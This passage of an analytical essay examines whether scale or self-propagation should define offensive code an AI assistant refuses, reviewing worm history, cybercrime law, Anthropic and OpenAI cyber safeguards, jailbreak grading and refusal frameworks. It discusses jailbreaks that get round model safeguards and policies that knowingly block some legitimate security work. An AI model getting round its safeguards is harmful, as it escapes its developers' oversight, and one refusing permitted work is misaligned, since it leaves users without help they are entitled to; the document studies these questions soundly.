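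Johansmeyer used estimates from one security firm, mi2g, to choose or support his figures for SoBig, MyDoom, Klez and Swen, which together account for 57 per cent of the losses. The firm gave no method for these estimates, and critics accused it of spreading fear about cyberterrorism. Johansmeyer suggests that this criticism is perhaps the best sign of the firm's credibility, which is hard to accept. For MyDoom, another source gave a range of $4 billion to $22 billion, well below the $38 billion he chose.

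The losses per infection give another reason for doubt. They work out to a little over $25,000 per machine for both Slammer and WannaCry, and about $13,000 for Code Red, although the first report on the Code Red outbreak found no significant damage to infected machines. Some estimators probably multiplied the number of infections by an assumed cost for each. If so, the estimated losses rise with the number of infections partly because the estimators assumed they would.

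Still, the broad pattern would hold even if the early figures were greatly exaggerated. Dividing every figure from 1998 to 2004 by ten would reduce the total to $92 billion, and worms of both kinds would still account for 68 per cent of it. Conficker, WannaCry and NotPetya would then make up more than half of the worms' share.

None of the four events since 2017 involved self-spreading code, and together they cost only $5.3 billion. Johansmeyer's *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend* puts the cost of four recent catastrophes at $5.7 billion and argues that the economic threat remains manageable. Elsewhere, he argues that losses stay limited because the damage is reversible, whereas a hurricane can leave tens of thousands of places needing physical repairs. Natural disasters cost $320 billion in 2024 alone, nearly as much as all 24 events on his list combined.

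Dollar totals leave out harms such as the hospital appointments that WannaCry disrupted, but they suggest that wide attacks are expensive mainly because they cause many losses that people can recover from. An attack on far fewer machines can be worse if victims can't quickly undo the damage or if many people depend on those machines.

### Severe harm from one way in

Change Healthcare handles medical claims and payments between American hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. In February 2024 criminals used a stolen password to enter its network through a remote-access service that required no second login check, and later encrypted its systems. Pharmacies had trouble processing prescriptions, and many hospitals and doctors waited weeks for payment.

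Johansmeyer puts the Change Healthcare loss at $1.6 billion. That is the upper end of an April 2024 forecast of the cost to the company's owner, UnitedHealth, so it leaves out what pharmacies and hospitals lost. His figure for CDK, which supplies software to car dealers, comes from an estimate of the dealers' losses. The two figures therefore measure different things, and the Change Healthcare one is probably much too low.

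In May 2021 criminals used a stolen password to enter the network of Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Their ransomware hit office computers, and the company shut down the pipeline as a precaution. It stayed shut for several days, and panic buying emptied many filling stations.

The December 2015 attack on Ukraine's electricity grid is a clearer case of deliberate sabotage. Attackers who had spent months inside the networks of three regional power companies took control of the operators' screens and opened circuit breakers one after another. About 225,000 customers lost power for several hours. Attacking a fourth company would probably have taken months of separate preparation, so the operation was close to what Herley calls a non-scalable attack.

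These attacks show that the number of machines disabled is a good guide to harm only when no machine matters much more than the others. Suppose an attack disables *N* machines, *d* people depend on each one, and each of those people suffers harm *h*. If nobody depends on more than one of the machines, the total harm is *N* × *d* × *h*. A scalable attack makes *N* large with little extra effort. In the Ukraine attacks, *N* was small but *d* was very large, because a few control-room computers served whole towns.

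The proposed line would have allowed an assistant to help with all of these attacks, none of which needed a worm or a harness. Defenders of the line can fairly reply that a developer can prohibit them under another rule, but they would then be conceding that scalability is not a necessary mark of a weapon.

### A worm built for one plant

Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, reached many machines but was meant to damage very few. It spread through USB sticks and local networks to roughly 100,000 computers, most of them in Iran. On nearly all of them it did nothing except try to spread. Its payload looked for industrial controllers set up like those that ran the centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. When it found them, it changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing the operators normal readings. Researchers and journalists generally attribute Stuxnet to the United States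 and Israel, although neither government has officially acknowledged it.

Stuxnet had several of the features that Adams and colleagues recommend. It checked where it was before doing damage, limited how many computers an infected USB stick could infect, and was set to stop spreading after a certain date. Its creators still lost control of its spread, which reached far beyond Natanz, but they largely kept control of what it damaged. The claim that a worm's author loses control is therefore only partly true of Stuxnet.

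An assistant would also have to consider how a worm could be reused after its first release. The part of Stuxnet most valuable to other attackers was its spreading code. Its payload was useless against almost any other target, but someone who replaced it with code to wipe disks would have had a destructive worm whose spreading code had already reached 100,000 computers. A narrow payload makes a worm much less harmful to release, but only slightly less dangerous to hand over, because the recipient can change the payload.

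### Five other marks

Several signs other than scalability could be used to identify a weapon. Each captures something important, but each would also miss serious attacks or interfere with honest work.

| Mark | What it catches | What it misses | Honest work it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated intent | A user who says he wants to extort money from a hospital | Anyone who lies, or who causes damage by mistake as Morris did | A student's badly worded question |
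| Reliability | An exploit like EternalBlue that works on many versions of Windows | Mirai's password guessing | Penetration tests, which need exploits that don't crash machines |
| Concealment | SolarWinds and Stuxnet | Slammer and WannaCry | Tests of whether staff notice an intruder |
| Destructive payload | WannaCry, NotPetya and the attack on Change Healthcare | The Morris worm, Slammer and the theft of mail from Exchange servers | Wiping old disks and simulating ransomware |
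| Choice of target | The attacks on Ukraine's grid | The later Exchange attackers, who took any server they could | Authorised tests of hospitals and power companies |

Stated intent is the easiest of these marks to fake. Attackers' actions during a break-in do not always reveal their intent either. Adams and colleagues note that spies and saboteurs often use the same techniques and tools to enter a network and move around it, and that the difference may appear only when they start copying data or causing damage.

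Reliability is a poor reason to refuse a request, because an unreliable exploit can crash the machine it runs on, which is why Adams and colleagues want governments to test their tools thoroughly. An unreliable exploit also makes a poor worm, as the BlueKeep example showed, so making an exploit reliable helps attackers, but it helps penetration testers just as much.

Careful attackers are more likely than reckless ones to hide their activity. Adams and colleagues say that reckless activity is often noisy, although a lazy spy can be noisy too. A rule based on concealment would therefore have caught SolarWinds but missed Slammer, which disrupted far more bystanders.

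The strongest alternative to scalability is a destructive payload. It accounts for much of the difference in harm between WannaCry and Adylkuzz, which used the same exploit, and it covers the attacks on Change Healthcare and Colonial Pipeline, which scalability misses. But many legitimate programs also delete or encrypt files, so a rule based on destructive payloads would depend heavily on whose files they are. It would also miss many large losses. In a rough sorting of Johansmeyer's list, code that deleted, overwrote or locked files in at least some versions accounts for about half of the total losses. That share falls to a little over a quarter if MyDoom is counted as non-destructive because its first version deleted nothing. The list leaves out destructive attacks on single victims, so these shares somewhat understate how much harm destructive payloads cause.

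A rule based on choice of target would catch an attacker who names a power company but miss one who breaks into whatever answers a scan, even if that includes a hospital. A rule based on scalability would do almost the reverse. A rule about targets would also have to cover the machines attackers pass through to reach them. Adams and colleagues report that Russian state hackers have used medical devices as stepping stones when they could easily have used something less dangerous.

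Reach alone is a weaker sign of a weapon than any of the five signs. A faulty CrowdStrike update crashed millions of computers in July 2024 because the company's security software updates itself automatically wherever customers have installed it, as many browsers and operating systems do. Most useful software is similarly scalable, since another copy costs almost nothing.

Self-propagation is much rarer in ordinary software than concealment or a destructive payload, so a rule against it would interfere less with everyday programming. Software companies normally send updates from their own servers to customers who have installed the product, so an ordinary program has no reason to break into another machine and start a copy there. Running exploits against many machines is also rare among ordinary programs, but it is a normal part of testing a large network.

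### Heavier penalties and banned tools

Legislators have mostly used scale to decide how severely to punish an attack rather than which tools to ban.

Section 1030 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to send a program to intentionally damage someone else's computer without authorisation. The maximum sentence for a first offence is normally one year in prison, but it rises to ten if the offence damages ten or more computers within a year. Any of five other harms has the same effect: losses of at least $5,000, interference with medical care, physical injury, a threat to public health or safety, or damage to certain government computers.

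The ten-computer provision is useful against botnets, because each owner may lose so little that prosecutors would struggle to prove $5,000 in losses. But damage to one hospital computer can lead to the same ten-year maximum if it interferes with a patient's care. An attacker who intentionally damages a computer and knowingly or recklessly causes a death can receive a life sentence, even if only one machine was involved. Private victims can't sue under the ten-computer provision alone. The section doesn't make it an offence simply to write or keep a worm, although it punishes attempts and conspiracies.

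Article 7 of *Directive 2013/40/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) requires EU member states to punish people who make or distribute a program "designed or adapted primarily" for certain computer crimes, if they intend someone to use it that way. The article doesn't mention the number of targets. The directive requires direct intent because, according to its preamble, people may produce a tool well suited to attacks for a legitimate purpose, such as testing security.

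The directive considers the number of systems affected only in its rules on punishment. For most of the offences, a country's maximum sentence must be at least two years. For damaging data or seriously disrupting a system, it must be at least three years if the attacker used such a tool to affect "a significant number" of systems, and at least five if the attack caused serious damage, hit critical infrastructure or was the work of a criminal organisation. The directive therefore requires a higher maximum for severe harm to one important system than for affecting many systems without such harm. The three-year rule does not apply to someone who breaks into many machines but leaves the data and systems undisturbed.

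The directive builds on the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001, a treaty on cybercrime whose Article 6 covers the misuse of devices, including programs. The convention's *Explanatory Report* describes a long debate over which devices to ban. The drafters thought a ban on devices made exclusively for crime would be too narrow, because prosecutors could rarely prove that a device had no other purpose. They also rejected a ban on every device, since guilt would then depend entirely on the owner's intentions. They settled on devices "objectively designed, or adapted, primarily" for committing an offence, and excluded tools created for authorised testing.

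The convention allows countries to require that a person possess several such devices before possession becomes a crime. The number of devices serves as evidence of criminal intent, not as a measure of how many victims each one could reach. The newer United Nations Convention against Cybercrime also has an article on the misuse of devices.

The Budapest system comes closest to a ban based on scale in its treatment of botnets. The Council of Europe's *T-CY Guidance Notes* (2019), which set out how the convention's members interpret it, say that Article 6 covers all botnets and the programs used to create or run them. Their reason is that botnets exist mainly to commit offences. The notes mention the number of affected systems separately, as a ground on which countries may impose a heavier sentence.

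The law of war goes further, because it bans some weapons regardless of what their users intend. Under the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions on protecting civilians, an attack is indiscriminate if it uses a weapon that cannot be aimed at a specific military target, or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. The test depends on control rather than size, so a small weapon that cannot be aimed is unlawful even though a bomb that destroys a large military base may be lawful.

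A worm that damages whatever it can reach fits this idea of an indiscriminate weapon well, but a harness does not, because its operator can give it a list of military targets. Using a harness against every vulnerable machine would still be indiscriminate. Stuxnet would be easier to defend than NotPetya because it did little physical damage outside the plant it was built for. These rules apply only in armed conflict, so for an AI developer they are an analogy, not a legal test.

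Legislators' reluctance to ban tools because of their scale is some evidence against treating scale as the main mark of a weapon. But courts usually judge people after the act, when investigators may have counted the infected machines, seized the suspect's messages and questioned witnesses. An assistant has to answer before anyone has run the code, and it knows little about who is asking. A test of intent that works reasonably well in court may therefore work badly for an assistant, which has more reason than a court to rely on what the code does.

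### Worms and harnesses need different answers

Software can be a weapon without spreading itself, as the attacks on Ukraine's grid show. Self-propagation doesn't always make software a weapon either, because a company can learn something useful by releasing a limited worm on its own network. But an assistant can treat self-propagation as nearly sufficient, because few honest people need a new worm, and a worm written for one of them would become a weapon if someone else obtained it and removed its limits. This argument would still hold if most of the old loss estimates were wrong, because it depends on loss of control and the small number of honest users.

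A harness that can attack many systems is not necessarily a weapon, since companies run the same software on their own networks. A harness can also be a weapon without that ability, because breaking into one stranger's server is already an attack, though breaking into a thousand is worse. The ability to attack many systems without their owners' consent is a nearly sufficient mark of a weapon, but mostly because of the missing consent.

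American and European law treat the number of systems affected in roughly this way. A developer could do the same by prohibiting unauthorised exploitation of even one system and using the number of systems to decide the response, such as whether to refuse a single request or ban the account.

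## What do AI developers' rules say about scale and self-propagation?

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish several kinds of rules about cyberattacks. A usage policy sets out what customers may do with the company's models. A list of categories guides how the company trains a model or the classifiers around it, which affects what the assistant refuses. The terms of a verified-access programme define who can avoid some of those refusals. These rules don't always match. For example, a company's classifiers may block a request for a worm that its usage policy seems to allow.

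Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who uses its products. Anthropic has also published the categories that its classifiers use for Claude Fable 5. In October 2026, it replaced the single level of its Cyber Verification Program with three tiers. OpenAI describes its categories in system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and safeguards. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) sets out three of these categories, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the safeguards on a much more capable model released in September 2026. Security staff who want fewer refusals can apply to OpenAI's Daybreak programme, but they must accept its Cyber Abuse Policy.

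| Rules | Date | What they cover | Do they mention scale? | Do they allow authorised work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's usage policy | Undated | Ban "automated tools designed to compromise multiple systems at scale without authorization" | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 categories | 2026 | Block worms, "self-spreading mechanisms" and exploit development; treat scanning of public systems as low-risk | No | Not for worms, and not yet for exploits |
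| Anthropic's verified-access tiers | October 2026 | Open exploit development to approved teams; ban mass destruction, extortion and some other harms in every tier | Only in "mass destruction" | Yes, apart from the listed bans |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex categories | February 2026 | Put "high-scale scanning" under high-risk dual use, and executable malware on other people's systems under harmful actions | Yes, for scanning | Yes, for dual-use work |
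| OpenAI's Astra safeguards | September 2026 | Limit "scaled agentic vulnerability research" to verified users | Yes, for finding flaws | Yes, for verified users |
| OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy | Undated | Ban compromising an information system with malicious intent or without authorisation | No | Yes |

### Anthropic's ban on tools for attacking many systems

Anthropic's usage policy comes closest to the proposed mass-exploitation clause. It prohibits exploiting a vulnerability or gaining access without permission, even on one system, but those items concern what a user does to a system. The item on automated tools, which refers to scale, also covers someone who builds a harness and sells it without ever running it.

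The item also avoids a gap in the proposed clause because it refers to compromising systems and doesn't require an exploit. It would therefore cover Mirai's guessing of default passwords and a script that uses thousands of stolen GitHub accounts.

The policy doesn't define "multiple" or "at scale". This matters less than it might, since anyone who used a tool against even three strangers' computers would break other items on the list. It is harder to decide what a tool is "designed to" do, because companies and criminals can use the same harness. An assistant therefore can't always tell from the code whether this item applies.

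Worms don't appear by name in the usage policy, but the policy prohibits creating malware, and anyone who released a worm on other people's computers would break several of its items. However, every item in the section is subject to an exemption for research, testing and tool development on systems that the user owns or has permission to test. A company that wrote something like EternalGlue for its own network would therefore seem to comply.

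Anthropic can tailor its restrictions to a government customer's public mission and legal powers if it judges that the contract and safeguards would adequately limit the harm. Such a contract could in principle cover an operation like the FBI's removal of web shells, so the ban on tools for attacking many systems is not absolute, even where the systems' owners haven't agreed.

### Worms in the Fable 5 categories

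The classifiers for Fable 5 are stricter than the usage policy. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, from prohibited use to benign use. Prohibited uses include developing, improving, modifying or debugging malware such as worms, and delivering or spreading malware, including through self-spreading mechanisms.

This wording applies to someone who adds a new exploit to an existing worm, as happened with Mirai. It also includes supply-chain compromise, which would cover both the SolarWinds backdoor and Shai-Hulud's infected packages.

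Anthropic prohibits these activities because it believes attackers gain far more from them than defenders do. Defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as avoiding detection or copying data out of a network, but Anthropic blocks these techniques because they can do great harm and often appear in real attacks. As with any bright line, it accepts blocking some legitimate work in order to have a firmer limit.

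But self-propagation is only one item on Anthropic's list of prohibitions, which also includes ransomware, software for controlling compromised machines, denial of service, and sabotage of power or water supplies. Many of these can do severe harm through a single computer. The company says it may add or remove items, which makes the list less like one of Schelling's focal points, since people can't be sure the limit will stay where it is.

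Mass exploitation isn't on the prohibited list. Breaking into systems, attacking passwords and developing exploits all belong to the next category, high-risk dual use, regardless of the number of targets. Anthropic says honest and harmful work in this category differ in who is doing it and with what authorisation. It can't yet limit access to people it knows are acting honestly, so it intends to block the whole category on Fable 5. A request for a harness that includes an exploit should therefore fail whether the user names one target or many.

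Anthropic classes scanning public systems as low-risk dual use. It expects to allow many such requests but also blocks a large fraction of them as a safety margin, so a researcher who asks for help with a ZMap survey might get it one day and be refused the next. Analysis of existing malware and questions about old vulnerabilities count as benign, so a student should be able to ask how the Morris worm spread.

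Anthropic does consider scale when it grades *jailbreaks*, ways of prompting a model that get round its safeguards. Its draft framework rates them from 0 to 4, using four scores:

- how much the jailbreak adds to the tools an attacker already has
- how many different tasks and targets it works on
- how little effort it takes to use
- how easy it is to discover

The second score partly reflects scale, because a technique that works widely can let an attacker hit many targets. But a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets an overall rating of 0, however widely it works. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. It would have been serious if a jailbreak had made a model find the flaw before other tools could, but the same jailbreak would rate 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

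### What verified users can get

Before the October change, verified users of Claude's Opus and Sonnet models could unlock high-risk dual-use work but not prohibited uses. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* described prohibited uses as "almost always used maliciously" and gave ransomware and mass theft of data as examples, but it did not mention worms.

The new tiers apply to recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, so the categories published for Fable 5 are not a reliable guide to what a verified user of those models can get.

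| Tier | What it covers | Who can apply | Usual limit on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, and checking whether reported vulnerabilities are real | Organisations and individuals | None |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, imitation of real attackers, and development of exploits and offensive tools | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical infrastructure, and research into the most severe techniques | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | 25 |

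In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with a stated malicious purpose. The list covers harms and motives but not methods of spreading. It would prohibit a copy of WannaCry with a working ransom payload, but it doesn't directly address a harmless worm that reports which machines it reached.

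Anthropic may still prohibit worms even though the list doesn't mention them, because the company says the list covers only some of what it prohibits, and the usage policy still applies in full. A penetration tester reading the page can't tell whether Claude would write a worm limited to a client's approved addresses. EternalGlue was an offensive tool that imitated a real attack, and Red Team Access covers both kinds of work, but Anthropic might still consider self-propagation too dangerous to unlock.

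The programme handles authorisation mainly by vetting the testers. A company's own red team, the staff who imitate attackers, must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also needs evidence of its skills, such as professional certificates or a redacted report from an earlier test. A small testing firm can qualify with two certified testers, a year of business registration, public information about its services, and a document or reference from recent work. For the two higher tiers, organisations must also attest that they run background checks and control outgoing network traffic, which would help contain an experiment that went wrong.

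A firm that tests its clients' networks needs separate approval for that work. The clients may receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, and may not prompt the model themselves. All this makes it more likely that a user is honest, but the assistant still can't tell from it who owns a particular address. A verified tester could still enter the wrong address range, and Anthropic would have to rely on monitoring to notice.

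### OpenAI's categories

In its February categories, OpenAI treated large scans more cautiously than Anthropic treats scanning on Fable 5. It classed "high-scale scanning" as high-risk dual use, along with complex exploitation and using AI agents to look for vulnerabilities. Yet OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a developer guide from the same period, lists high-scale scanning among techniques that "underpin important defensive work".

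OpenAI let logged-in users do this high-risk work by default, but monitored it and required identity checks from those who did it often. It also sent some suspicious requests to an older model, GPT-5.2. A university researcher planning an internet survey might therefore have got weaker help or had to prove their identity.

The most serious of the three categories, harmful actions, covered help with unauthorised or destructive acts on other people's systems. Its examples were executable malware, theft of passwords or data, destructive actions and *chained exploitation* (combining several exploits to get further into a target). A worm meant for strangers' computers would count as executable malware. OpenAI didn't name harnesses, but using one without permission would presumably count as an unauthorised act. OpenAI took the number of addresses into account when classifying a scan, but its definition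 of harmful actions covered break-ins at one company as well as at thousands.

These categories reflect the kind of attack OpenAI was most worried about. Its threat model for GPT-5.3-Codex covered sustained campaigns that use custom tools and adapt to defences. OpenAI distinguished these from conventional abuse, which it described as opportunistic and simple, and gave basic malware and opportunistic ransomware as examples. Many of the botnets that inexperienced people built from Mirai's code would count as conventional abuse despite their reach. Other rules covered ordinary cybercrime. A 2025 version of OpenAI's *Usage policies*, since replaced, prohibited "malicious or abusive cyber activity".

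OpenAI also concluded that it could best assess the most serious risks by looking at whole operations rather than single actions. A bright line applies to a single action, so an assistant can refuse one piece of code without knowing what the user plans to do next. OpenAI's approach is better at catching an attacker who splits a job into innocent-looking requests, but it needs more information than one request provides.

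By September, OpenAI had updated its policy to deal better with AI agents. For Astra, OpenAI restricts some dual-use work to verified users, including "scaled agentic vulnerability research" and the development of chained exploits. "Scaled" here describes the search for flaws, not the number of machines someone attacks, so it could apply to a software foundation that uses hundreds of agents to check its own code.

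Repeated attempts at scaled vulnerability research can also prompt OpenAI to review an account. The company may then add monitoring, refuse more kinds of request, suggest verified access, or suspend the user. Scale is one factor in how strongly OpenAI responds, much as it is in American and European law.

### Refusals well short of the proposed line

Astra's standard safeguards block requests that fall well short of a worm or a harness. In OpenAI's tests, the model completed 2.4 per cent of requests for a proof of concept under those safeguards and 92 per cent with Daybreak Blue, the lower tier of verified access. For tasks in which the user imitates an attacker, the figure rose from 7.4 to 76.9 per cent. Some limits remain with Blue, since Astra fully completed only 3.5 per cent of a separate set of advanced cyber requests.

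OpenAI had introduced the Blue and Red tiers by 11 August, when *OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak Cyber Models* (Ticong, 2026) reported on them. The current terms are stricter than those test results might suggest. OpenAI says Blue reduces Astra's refusals only for users whose organisation also has Red approval. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red approval, which individuals can't apply for. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, requires a further approval.

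Users in every tier must follow the Cyber Abuse Policy. It prohibits compromising the integrity, confidentiality or availability of "an information system", so compromising one system is enough to breach it. The policy also covers dual-use work done with malicious intent, without authorisation or beyond what the owner authorised. A verified tester who breaks into a single supplier's server by mistake has exceeded their permission, even though another tester with written permission for 60,000 machines could test them all without exceeding theirs.

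### Scale as a measure of what a model can do

Scale matters more in how OpenAI decides whether a model needs stronger safeguards. Its Preparedness Framework sets capability levels, and a model reaches the High level in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It can do so by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. This closely matches Herley's account, in which the main bottleneck is the human effort each target takes.

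GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High, although the company had no definitive evidence that it belonged at that level. OpenAI had studied past attacks that did severe harm in either of these two ways and found that all of them required the attackers to find advanced exploits, automate an attack from start to finish, and work consistently enough to scale up the damage or escape notice.

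OpenAI measured consistency with CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can find and exploit flaws in web applications in a sealed environment. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 per cent. GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had judged not consistent enough for the High level, scored 87 per cent. The difference is about one challenge out of 34, so this test alone gives little reason to put the two models at different levels. The newer model did much better at attacking simulated networks, succeeding in 80 per cent of scenarios compared with 53 per cent for its predecessor. CVE-Bench measures whether a model can succeed repeatedly on different applications, as an attacker at scale would need to, but it doesn't test whether the model can run a campaign against thousands of owners or write a worm.

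Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the next level, Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions for this level, either of which is enough. A model meets the first if it can find flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about and develop working exploits for them (*zero-day* exploits) in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It meets the second if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

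In the first condition, "many" refers to the number of well-defended systems the model can find new ways into, not the number of computers an attacker then breaks into. A zero-day exploit for one popular browser counts as one system but could endanger far more people than exploits for a dozen rare industrial products. The second condition doesn't require a large number of anything, so a model could meet it by planning attacks that each damage one power company.

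Whether the evidence shows that Astra can break into "many" such systems is partly a matter of judgement. OpenAI describes two expert-led tests, one on a browser and one on an operating system. Astra took 29 hours to build a working attack on a version of the browser without some of its usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It took less than 12 hours to build an attack on the operating system. Irregular, which tested Astra separately, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware but did not successfully attack any fully hardened target.

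OpenAI also lists three catastrophes that its safeguards for Astra should help prevent. One is the development of a "wormable exploit against a widely deployed system", such as EternalBlue. This description identifies the exploit as the danger, not the code that copies the worm, so it doesn't fit Mirai, which spread by guessing passwords.

The other two scenarios are the disruption of critical infrastructure and an intrusion into international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. Neither requires an attacker to reach many machines, so OpenAI treats wide spread as only one of several ways an attack could be catastrophic.

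### Where the companies agree

Anthropic and OpenAI both prohibit breaking into even one system without permission. They also limit exploit development on their most capable models to vetted users, or block it altogether. Both restrictions begin much closer to ordinary security work than the proposed line would. An ordinary user of Fable 5 or Astra who can't get a proof-of-concept exploit is unlikely to get a complete worm built around one.

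Anthropic and OpenAI differ over scanning, which OpenAI's February categories treated as riskier when done on a large scale. Anthropic's Fable 5 categories explicitly name worms and self-spreading mechanisms, while OpenAI's February categories cover worms only as a form of malware.

None of these texts sets an absolute ban based on scale alone. Anthropic's ban on tools for attacking many systems depends on authorisation, and OpenAI mainly uses scale to rate its models and decide which users need closer checks. Fable 5's block on worms comes closest to an absolute rule, because Anthropic intends to apply it even to authorised testers. But that block is based on self-propagation rather than the number of victims, and Anthropic reserves the right to change it.

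The proposed line would therefore make the most difference for verified users. They can already get working exploits, so it matters more whether the assistant will also write code that spreads them. Anthropic's list of universal bans, which still applies to these users, doesn't mention self-propagation, and OpenAI says only that its access programmes don't permit the "highest-risk categories of assistance". An explicit rule on worms would affect few of these users, and firms like NCC Group would know whether they could use an assistant to build another tool like EternalGlue.

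## How can an assistant tell such code from ordinary security work?

A rule against worms and mass exploitation is useful only if an assistant can recognise requests for them. The assistant has to judge from the request, the code and, when it works as an agent, the results of the commands it runs.

### What the assistant can observe

Five questions cover most of what the proposed line needs.

An assistant can usually tell from a program's code whether the program starts copies of itself on other machines. Some ordinary administration looks similar, such as a script that copies itself to forty servers and runs on each. That script self-propagates if each copy looks for more servers, but not if an administrator listed the forty, because then a person chose every machine.

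An assistant can tell from the code whether a program reads a list of targets that somebody supplies or builds one from a search or a scan. It can't tell from the code whether the owners of the listed systems agreed to have them targeted.

One sign is whether the code exploits a flaw or only checks for it. A check might read a version number, or send a request that a patched machine responds to differently from an unpatched one. Turning a check into an exploit can take a lot of work or very little, depending on the flaw.

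An assistant can check whether anything enforces a list of authorised systems. A comment that reads "authorised use only" doesn't restrict what the program does, and a list inside the program can be edited. A limit outside the program is stronger. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI ran its Codex agent in the cloud with network access off by default, and users who turned it on could restrict the agent to chosen sites. But a setting like this shows only which sites the user chose, not whether their owners gave permission.

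*Does a person approve each step?* If someone has to approve every break-in, the tool can't work much faster than that person, and a mistake like Morris's is less likely to get out of control. Approval doesn't stop an attacker, though, who would simply approve every break-in.

An assistant can tell by reading the code whether it copies itself, how it chooses targets and whether it exploits them. A list of permitted targets and required approvals are less reliable signs, because whoever receives the code can remove them. They should count for more when the assistant runs the tool itself and something outside the user's control enforces them.

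### Five requests

The table applies these questions to five requests. The verdicts assume the developer has worded the line to close the gaps that Mirai and Shai-Hulud exposed.

| Request | Copies itself? | Source of targets | Exploits flaws? | Verdict | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An inventory scan of the user's own network | No | An address range from the user | No | Allow | It doesn't break into anything |
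| A vulnerability check on a client's listed machines | No | The client's list | No | Allow | It looks for flaws without using them |
| A tool that finds vulnerable machines on the internet and breaks into them | No | A search | Yes | Refuse | It chooses machines whose owners haven't agreed |
| A spreading test with allowed addresses and an expiry date | Yes | Whatever it finds among the allowed addresses | Usually | Refuse | It starts copies of itself |
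| A package that republishes itself with stolen credentials | Yes | Whatever the credentials open | Not necessarily | Refuse | It puts copies of itself into other people's packages |

An assistant can't confirm that the network in the inventory scan belongs to the user, but that hardly matters because the scan wouldn't break into anything even on a stranger's network.

The vulnerability check is slightly riskier, since a dishonest user could learn which machines to attack. The code is much harder to judge if the client asks the tester to confirm each flaw by exploiting it, because the assistant can't tell from the code whether the client has given permission. The developer then needs another way to check, such as verified access.

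A tool that finds its own targets is the easiest to refuse, because no client can have given permission to target machines that nobody has identified yet.

Refusing to write the spreading test hurts honest users more than any other refusal. Because the recipient could delete the address list and expiry date, the assistant has to treat the test like any other worm. The assistant could still help the company plan a test with an existing tool such as Infection Monkey, interpret the results and fix the weaknesses.

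The malicious package resembles legitimate release tools, which also publish new versions automatically, but those tools use a maintainer's own credentials to update that maintainer's packages. Neither clause, read strictly, covers the malicious package or Shai-Hulud, so the self-propagation clause should include code that places copies of itself where other people's computers will run them.

### Rating each request on five factors

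Under the proposed line, one fact settles each of these cases. Linder and colleagues would instead have a developer rate every request on five factors:

- *offensive action contribution*, how much of an attack the reply would carry out
- *offensive risk*, how much harm that attack could do
- *technical complexity*, how much expertise the reply shows
- *defensive benefit*, how much the reply could improve somebody's security
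- *expected frequency*, how often legitimate users make such a request

Offensive risk, which includes scalability, has five levels from negligible to critical. Each level's description includes how far the harm could spread, from a few initial targets to several countries, but a request needs to fit only some of the description. In the example for the critical level, a user asks an assistant to reprogram a single hospital's backup power so that it starts late unless his own account is still active. This could kill patients without spreading anywhere, and the proposed line would not cover it.

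Requests that look almost identical can also receive different risk ratings. Linder and colleagues compare two prompts about making software start automatically, one for Windows and one for a Cisco network device. Their experts rated the Windows request as low risk and the Cisco request as medium. Honest users ask about Windows much more often, and intruders are harder to detect on the Cisco device.

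The developer then needs a policy for deciding how the assistant should respond to a request based on its ratings. Linder and colleagues give three examples without recommending any. Under the strictest, which is based only on risk and benefit, the assistant would refuse to suggest security improvements to a company's domain-name settings, because the experts rated that request medium risk. The two looser policies would allow it.

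The spreading test shows how far weighing factors can differ from applying a bright line. The test would probably rate high for contribution and benefit, and low for frequency. Its risk rating depends on which use the developer considers. Linder and colleagues suggest listing the attacks a reply could plausibly support, then either averaging their ratings or taking the worst. An average might favour helping if most people who ask for a limited worm would leave the limits in place. The worst case is that somebody removes them. Two developers who both use the five factors could therefore reach opposite answers, while the self-propagation clause is in effect always based on the worst case.

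The framework rests on expert judgement. The experts wrote prompts, rated them and looked for pairs with the same ratings that seemed to deserve different answers. They added factors until they could find no more obvious pairs. Linder and colleagues did not test whether software can assign the ratings. Even experienced people disagreed about some of them, such as how much skill it takes to extract data from one Windows file. An assistant applying the self-propagation clause has one main fact to establish, which is whether the code spreads itself.

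### Sorting requests by target

Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, decide mainly by what the user wants to attack. They divide targets into three zones:

- *Red* covers government, healthcare, power grids and transport. An agent should always refuse to attack these.
- *Green* covers obvious practice targets, such as servers built for security competitions. An agent should always help.
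- *Yellow* covers everything else, including most security work. The answer depends on the context.

They also want an agent to examine the target before it decides, for example by reading its web pages and security certificate, because the user's description may be wrong.

The red zone is also a bright line, but it depends on who the victim is, not how many there are. It would rule out an attack on one hospital or on the control rooms of Ukraine's power companies, which the proposed line would not. An attack on fifty thousand file-storage devices in ordinary offices would fall in the yellow zone. When a user asks for a tool that finds its own targets, nobody can assign it to a zone, because the targets are still unknown.

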